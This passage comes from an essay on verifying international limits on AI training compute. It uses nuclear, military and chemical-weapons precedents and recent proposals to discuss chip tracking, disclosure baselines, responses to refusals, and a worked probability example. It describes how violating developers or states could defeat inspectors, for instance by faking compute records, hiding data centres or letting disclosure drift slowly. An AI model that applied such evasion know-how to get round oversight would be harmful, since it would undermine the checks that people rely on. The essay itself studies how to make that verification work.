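Checking the reports would be harder. Nuclear inspectors can compare the amount of material that should be in a plant with the amount they measure, and they call the difference "material unaccounted for". An AI inspector could try something similar with chip-hours. A 2,000-chip hall has 1.44 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. If the operator's records explain 1.2 million of them, the remaining 240,000 could supply about 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP at the speed assumed earlier, or 3.5% of a 10^25 cap. But idle chips would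 leave the same gap, and a false entry in the records could hide it. Unlike uranium, which inspectors can weigh again later, a finished calculation may leave behind only logs that the operator controls.

### Forty-eight hours to explain

The Vienna Document, an agreement among the members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), applies a similar idea to armies. If a state is worried about another state's unusual and unscheduled military activity outside normal peacetime locations, it can ask for an explanation. The other state has 48 hours to reply. If the answer isn't good enough, the first state can call a meeting.

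Ukraine used this procedure on 11 February 2022, when Russia had well over 100,000 troops near its borders. Two days later Ukraine's foreign minister, Dmytro Kuleba, said Russia hadn't answered, and Ukraine asked for a meeting. Russia invaded on 24 February.

Ukraine had made a similar request about an earlier build-up in April 2021. Russia stayed away from the meeting that followed, then announced later that month that it was withdrawing troops, and did not invade that year. Because Russia was uncooperative both times, its refusal to explain did little to distinguish preparations for war from a show of force. The troops themselves were much better evidence, and governments could already see them.

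The procedure was still useful because it put Russia's failure to answer on record within two days, whereas the dispute over the Minuteman shelters ended six years after the larger shelters appeared. Speed would matter for AI too, because the 2,000-chip hall could complete less than 1.5% of a training run at the 10^25 cap in 48 hours. A prompt question could therefore come long before the run was finished.

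The military baseline was easier to establish than an AI one would be. OSCE members exchange information about their forces every year and announce large exercises in advance, and other governments can check much of this by satellite. Barracks don't move, so troops in a field hundreds of kilometres from their base are clearly out of place. AI developers have no comparable fixed pattern for using their chips. They may switch thousands of chips from serving customers to research when demand falls overnight, so an agreement that required an explanation for each switch would produce many explanations of routine changes.

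### The missing physics papers

The best-known success of this kind of reasoning happened without any agreement in place. In early 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist serving in the air force, had helped make a discovery about nuclear fission, the splitting of atoms. He went to a library to see how foreign scientists had responded to it and found no response. American and British physicists had published eagerly on fission after its discovery became public in 1939, but now they seemed to have stopped.

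Flyorov inferred that the work had become secret because it might lead to a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme. He was right about the secrecy. American physicists had begun withholding papers on fission in 1940, and Britain and the United States were both working seriously on a weapon. The censorship protected the details of the research but helped Flyorov realise that it existed.

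Flyorov's inference was better than most for several reasons. The baseline was in public journals, so he could check it without anyone's cooperation. Many authors at different universities had stopped publishing on the same subject, which one physicist's illness or change of interests couldn't explain. They also had little commercial reason to hide basic physics. War work had taken many scientists away from their usual research, which could also have explained the missing papers, but it would have reduced publication in other subjects too.

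Even so, Flyorov couldn't tell from the missing papers how far the work had got or whether it would succeed. Stalin's government also had spies' reports about British bomb research, so it didn't have to rely on the missing papers. And people remember this case because there was a bomb programme behind it, while nobody keeps a list of subjects that disappeared from the journals because researchers lost interest in them.

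The same inference would be weaker for AI today. Anyone can see what is published, as Flyorov could, but companies already withhold their best methods for ordinary commercial reasons, and that practice has changed within a few years. If several companies suddenly stopped publishing on one narrow technique but kept publishing on everything else, their silence might be more informative. It would probably mean that the technique worked. An inspector would still have to ask whether anyone was using it to break an agreement, and the answer would depend on what the agreement prohibited.

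## How could a violator defeat the test, and what rules would keep it usable?

An AI developer that is breaking an agreement can publish every system card and risk report on time while it carries out a forbidden training run in a data hall that none of those documents mention. Flyorov noticed that American and British physicists had stopped publishing on fission, and he would have had much less to notice if they had kept printing harmless papers on it.

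In the earlier worked example, a departure had a likelihood ratio of 4 because 40% of violators and 10% of compliant developers departed from their declared practice. If violators were more careful and only 5% of them departed, the ratio would be 0.5, and a departure would be weak evidence that the developer was compliant.

A violator can easily look normal in public, because no public promise covers training compute. It is harder to fool an inspector who receives chip records every month, since the violator has to invent plausible work for every hour the forbidden run uses. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) similarly argues that open sources and published research might expose violators who aren't hiding, but that finding covert projects takes methods like intercepted communications, financial records of chip rentals and hiring, and even sting operations.

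### Evidence that doesn't depend on disclosure

Scher and Thiergart's proposal starts with tracking chips. In the version they think is technically feasible today, each country reports where its AI data centres are and how many chips they hold. Inspectors visit to check that a random sample of the chips is present, and cameras monitor for any being removed. Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the few factories that make them than rely on finding secret data centres, which they think are too easy to hide.

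The operator then has to show what the chips have been doing. It keeps a register of its computing jobs, and inspectors re-run part of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trust. These steps are meant to show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run. If a country won't give inspectors access to its code, the inspectors could limit the flow of data between small groups of chips, with perhaps 128 in each group. A large training run needs much more traffic between groups than a text chatbot does, so the limit would block the run but allow the chatbot.

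Scher and Thiergart suggest a physical version of a baseline. An inspector gets temporary access to the code and records how much power the chips draw during approved work. Later the inspector checks only that the power draw stays close to the recorded pattern. Scher and Thiergart think that without the initial access to the code, a state could easily disguise training, for example by running it 20% slower so that it resembles ordinary use. They also have very little confidence in test results that a developer reports about itself and nobody checks.

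A RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, relies more on declarations, but only confidential ones. Organisations that own or use thousands of AI chips would declare the chips and what they did with them, including the models, data and code involved. The verifier would then check that the declarations are true, that the declared work obeys the rules, that known data centres aren't doing undeclared work, and that there are no hidden data centres.

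Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to do this:

- security features built into the chips
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure things like power use
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

The three technical methods need much more research before they could withstand a determined state. The other three could start soon, and they help against a violator with perfect paperwork, who still needs people. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors in the paper on OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 in the paper on Google's Gemini. They suggest that developers regularly send employees to brief meetings in a building secured by the verifier, with every meeting the same length so that nobody can spot a whistleblower. A violator could respond with a small, closely watched team, which will get easier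 as AI does more of the research.

Hidden sites remain a problem for every approach. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals, including these two, in *How to Catch a GPU*. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as violations require fewer chips. Satellites reliably find facilities that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to a company, but has located the buildings for only 15% of the total. Epoch looked only for large sites, so intelligence agencies could presumably find more.

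Koopmanschap and Barten sort the measures in the eight proposals into 34 categories, none of which involves comparing a developer's current disclosures with its past ones. The most similar measure is probably the "sanity check" in Baker and colleagues' paper, a test of whether an organisation's claimed activities make sense for it. Baker and colleagues would be suspicious, for instance, if a major AI company claimed to have spent $1 billion of compute on weather simulations. But they treat such checks as a supplement to stronger methods, and departures from a disclosure baseline seem suited to the same supplementary role.

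### What happens after a refusal?

Scher and Thiergart leave enforcement out of their report, and most of their methods need the monitored country to grant access. Baker and colleagues say in a footnote that an agreement could either presume that an uncooperative party has committed a substantive violation or define the lack of cooperation as a procedural violation.

Presuming a violation from a refusal is reasonable only for requests that compliant developers rarely refuse, so the presumption shouldn't apply to a demand for the model weights. Treating refusal as a procedural violation is safer, since the verification body only has to show that it was entitled to what it requested and didn't get it.

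Inspectors can also respond to a refusal without accusing anyone. A draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. If the treaty's verification body couldn't be sure enough how some chips were being used, the owner would have to switch them off, and inspectors would check that they stayed off. A developer that refused to cooperate would then lose the use of those chips whether or not it was hiding anything. This would give honest developers a strong reason to find some other way to satisfy the inspectors, but it would be a harsh response to a missing document if the chips were serving millions of customers.

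Baker and colleagues suggest a gentler sequence for ambiguous findings. The verifier would first ask for clarification, then investigate the particular site or activity, and then seek more intrusive checks than are normally allowed. It would demand a temporary shutdown only in extreme cases. They also suggest partial penalties, so that a state can't build up a serious violation from many ambiguous ones.

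### Developers that promise very little

If departures from a company's safety framework led to inspections, lawyers at every company would have an even stronger reason to delete numbers and dates from the framework, and the company with the vaguest commitments would look the most reliable.

An agreement could prevent this by setting a minimum that every developer must disclose to the verification body. The draft by Scher and colleagues has a similar rule for hardware. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each country would submit a register of every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, with their location, type, number and connections, and would update it at least every 90 days. A missing register would be a breach, whatever the country had promised before or its neighbours did.

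A list of chips isn't enough, though. The 2,000-chip hall in the earlier examples could perform 10^24 operations in about two weeks, so it could finish six forbidden runs between one update and the next without moving any chips. The draft relies on continuous checks inside data centres for this reason. For an agreement on training runs, a sensible minimum would also include the compute of each large run and a monthly account of chip-hours. If a developer left out an item, it would have to say so and give a reason, as California already requires for redactions.

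A legal minimum for disclosure can easily become the most that developers disclose. If the law requires five facts, a developer that used to share eight may decide that five is enough. The verification body could reduce this risk by recording the extra three as part of that developer's own practice. The developer could still stop sharing them, but it would have to explain the change.

### Developers that promise a lot

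Conversely, a simple count of departures penalises openness. Suppose an honest developer has a 3% chance of missing any given disclosure in a year, because of illness, software faults or an overworked legal team. A developer that has promised two disclosures has about a 6% chance of missing at least one, while a developer that has promised 20 has a 46% chance, so the more open company looks guilty nearly eight times as often. Comparisons should therefore use the share of promises each developer has missed, or only the items both have promised.

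It would also help to treat changes that the developer announces and explains beforehand differently from changes that the inspector discovers. Suppose the usual 10% of compliant developers and 40% of violators depart from normal secrecy. Compliant developers announce most of their changes, so 8% depart with notice and 2% without. Violators are more secretive, so 20% depart with notice and 20% without. An announced departure is then 2.5 times as likely from a violator as from a compliant developer, which raises a 5% probability of violation to 11.6%. A silent departure is 10 times as likely from a violator, which raises the same 5% to 34.5%.

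Violators would learn to announce their changes too. If they gave notice as often as everyone else, announced and unannounced departures would again both have a ratio of 4. The notice therefore has to commit the developer to something an inspector can check. It could name the item, the reason, the date the change takes effect, and the evidence the developer will provide instead. A violator who gave a false reason would then run a new risk of being discovered.

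Scher and colleagues' draft requires countries to tell the verification body at least 14 days before a planned transfer of chips and wait for its approval, though in an emergency they can report as soon as practicable. Requiring similar notice before a developer changes what it discloses would give inspectors time to look at a site before a record disappeared. Under this rule, Anthropic's published revisions of its safety policy would attract less suspicion than its unannounced decision not to give Mythos 5.1 to British testers before release.

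### Practice that drifts

A patient violator could withhold a little more each quarter. Suppose a developer gives inspectors 100 records a month and cuts that number by 5% every quarter. No single cut looks alarming, but after three years the inspectors receive only 54 records a month.

A record of each developer's practice at the start of the agreement would reveal both this slow drift and an industry-wide one, as long as the verification body always compares current practice with that record rather than with the previous quarter. The SALT negotiators also fixed their baseline at a starting date. Scher and colleagues point out that, decades earlier, the parties to the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty provided inventories of their capital ships and agreed to notify each other when they replaced one.

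A developer that sees an agreement coming could become more secretive before anyone records its normal level of secrecy. Old copies of public documents would reveal this change, but outsiders have no copies of what a company tells its regulator in private. For those private reports, the agreement would have to rely on the minimum disclosure it requires.

The record will also go out of date. A developer might promise to share its models' reasoning traces and then build a model that doesn't write any. The verification body would need to revise the record at fixed intervals, perhaps once a year, and keep the old versions. Otherwise a company could make 12 small revisions and claim it had never departed from the current text.

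### Work that becomes secret overnight

Governments can make a developer's departures from normal secrecy uninformative by ordering them. Scher and colleagues cite the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information on certain nuclear topics secret by default, even if a private company had created it. If a government did the same for AI, every developer in the country might stop publishing on the same day.

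An AI agreement could itself make developers publish less. The same draft bans research that would significantly advance AI towards superintelligence, and bans countries from sharing or publishing such research. Companies that had published their training methods for years would stop because the treaty required it, so their silence would, if anything, be a sign of compliance.

The remedy is a confidential channel to the verification body and an advance agreement that developers must still report what they make secret, though in a different way. Baker and colleagues describe technology that could make this more acceptable to governments. A computer that both sides have inspected would receive the developer's secret data, run an agreed test, and release only a pass or a fail. The UK's AI Security Institute has piloted this kind of confidential testing with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined.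 But Baker and colleagues expect that skilled attackers could break the protections on existing chips.

Some military sites will stay closed to foreign inspectors whatever the technology. Scher and colleagues would allow more automated checks and less physical access at sensitive sites. Scher and Thiergart recommend building AI data centres away from sensitive military installations, so that inspecting the data centres doesn't expose the installations. This does little to help with data centres that a military already runs.

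### Offering something else instead

The most useful rule for partial refusals comes from the Chemical Weapons Convention. A member that suspects another of cheating can request a challenge inspection of any site in that country. The inspected state can protect its secrets, but if it gives less than full access, it must "make every reasonable effort to provide alternative means" of resolving the concern. It can cite national security to protect something, but not to conceal a violation.

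Under the treaty, for example, a state may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment or log off computers before inspectors enter. If they ask about a covered object, the state might lift part of the cover. It might also let them look into a closed room from the doorway. Inspectors can choose buildings to visit at random. Their report must assess how much access and cooperation they received and whether it was enough to do their job, so they can record a partial refusal without having to call it a violation.

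This rule makes a refusal more informative. An honest developer can protect a real trade secret and still offer other evidence, so it should rarely refuse everything, but a violator may find that every adequate alternative would reveal the violation.

An AI agreement couldn't copy the chemical inspection rules exactly. Logging off the computers at a chemical plant protects information that has little to do with the chemicals, but at an AI data centre the computers are what inspectors need to check. The agreement would need its own list of acceptable alternatives, such as power records, staff interviews or re-running randomly chosen computing jobs.

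It would also need shorter deadlines. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, a state has up to ten days to answer a request for clarification, and it must explain how its answer resolves the matter. In ten days, a hall of 20,000 chips could complete about 70% of a training run at a cap of 10^25 FLOP, compared with about 7% for the 2,000-chip hall.

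Accusers can abuse these procedures too. The Soviet Union may have raised complaints to match the number made against it. A rival state could repeatedly ask an AI company for explanations to try to learn its methods. The convention's executive council can stop a challenge inspection within 12 hours if three-quarters of its members consider the request frivolous or abusive, and neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in that decision. The council can also consider making an abusive accuser pay some of the costs.

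There is little evidence of how well any of this works under pressure. By 2021 no state had requested a challenge inspection, although the United States had repeatedly accused Iran of breaking the convention. Governments may have feared that an inspection would find nothing, or that others would demand one in return.

### A hypothetical case from start to finish

Suppose an agreement caps training runs at 10^25 FLOP and requires developers to give notice of any change in what they disclose. When the agreement takes effect, one developer records that it gives the verification body a confidential monthly list of every job run in a hall of 20,000 chips. The body initially puts the probability that the developer is in violation at 5%.

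In the ninth month the developer sends only total chip-hours, without notice or explanation. At the rates assumed above for silent departures, the suspicion rises to 34.5%. This is too low for an accusation, but the hall could have completed two runs at the cap in that month, so the body asks for reasons at once.

It also orders the developer to preserve the month's records. Baker and colleagues suggest that, to protect privacy, developers might store data on how people use their models for only a few days if nothing looks wrong. Without the order, a developer could therefore delete the evidence during the ten days it has to reply, without breaking any rule.

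The developer answers that its government has just classified a new customer's work and that the job list would reveal what the customer is doing. The government confirms this, but the body leaves its estimate at 34.5%, because a government helping the developer cheat would say the same thing.

Since the developer can't provide the list, it has to offer an alternative. It proposes that inspectors pick 20 of the month's 14.4 million chip-hours at random. A data centre that both sides trust would re-run the work done in those hours and report only whether it matches the developer's records and is of a permitted kind. A run at the cap would have used about 48% of the month's chip-hours, so the chance of all 20 picks missing it is about one in half a million.

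The greater danger is that the developer has found a way to fake its records. Suppose 10% of violators could pass the test this way, and 95% of compliant developers would pass. The table shows how suspicion changes after a pass and after some other responses. Every row except the top one is for developers whose lists have already stopped without notice, and starts from a probability of 34.5%.

| Observation | Probability if violating | Probability if complying | Likelihood ratio | Chance of violation afterwards |
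|---|---|---|---|---|
| The job list stops without notice | 20% | 2% | 10 | 34.5% |
| The re-run work matches the records | 10% | 95% | 0.11 | 5.2% |
| Staff interviews reveal nothing wrong | 40% | 95% | 0.42 | 18.1% |
| The developer refuses every alternative | 50% | 5% | 10 | 84.0% |
| The same refusal, when governments often forbid alternatives | 50% | 40% | 1.25 | 39.7% |

In this case the work matches, and suspicion falls almost to its starting level. The body closes its inquiry, notes that the developer failed to give notice, and records monthly random checks as the hall's new baseline. It would need larger samples from then on, because a violator that spread the forbidden run over a year would use only about 4% of the hall's chip-hours, and 20 random picks would miss it 44% of the time. About 75 picks would give a 95% chance of catching it.

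If the developer had refused every alternative, there would still have been about a one-in-six chance that it was innocent. The body could have ordered it to switch off the hall until the question was settled, without declaring a violation. But if governments had never promised to allow alternatives, many honest developers would have had to refuse too, and the same refusal would have raised the probability of a violation only to about 40%.

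The ten-day deadline and the duty to offer alternatives come from the Chemical Weapons Convention. Scher and Thiergart propose re-running declared work, as do Baker and colleagues, and the shutdown comes from the draft treaty. The notice rule and all the percentages were invented for this example. Baker and colleagues list the trusted data centre among the things that still have to be built. Without it, the body might have had to rely on interviews, which would have left the suspicion at 18.1%. It would then have had to decide whether that was low enough to let the hall keep running.
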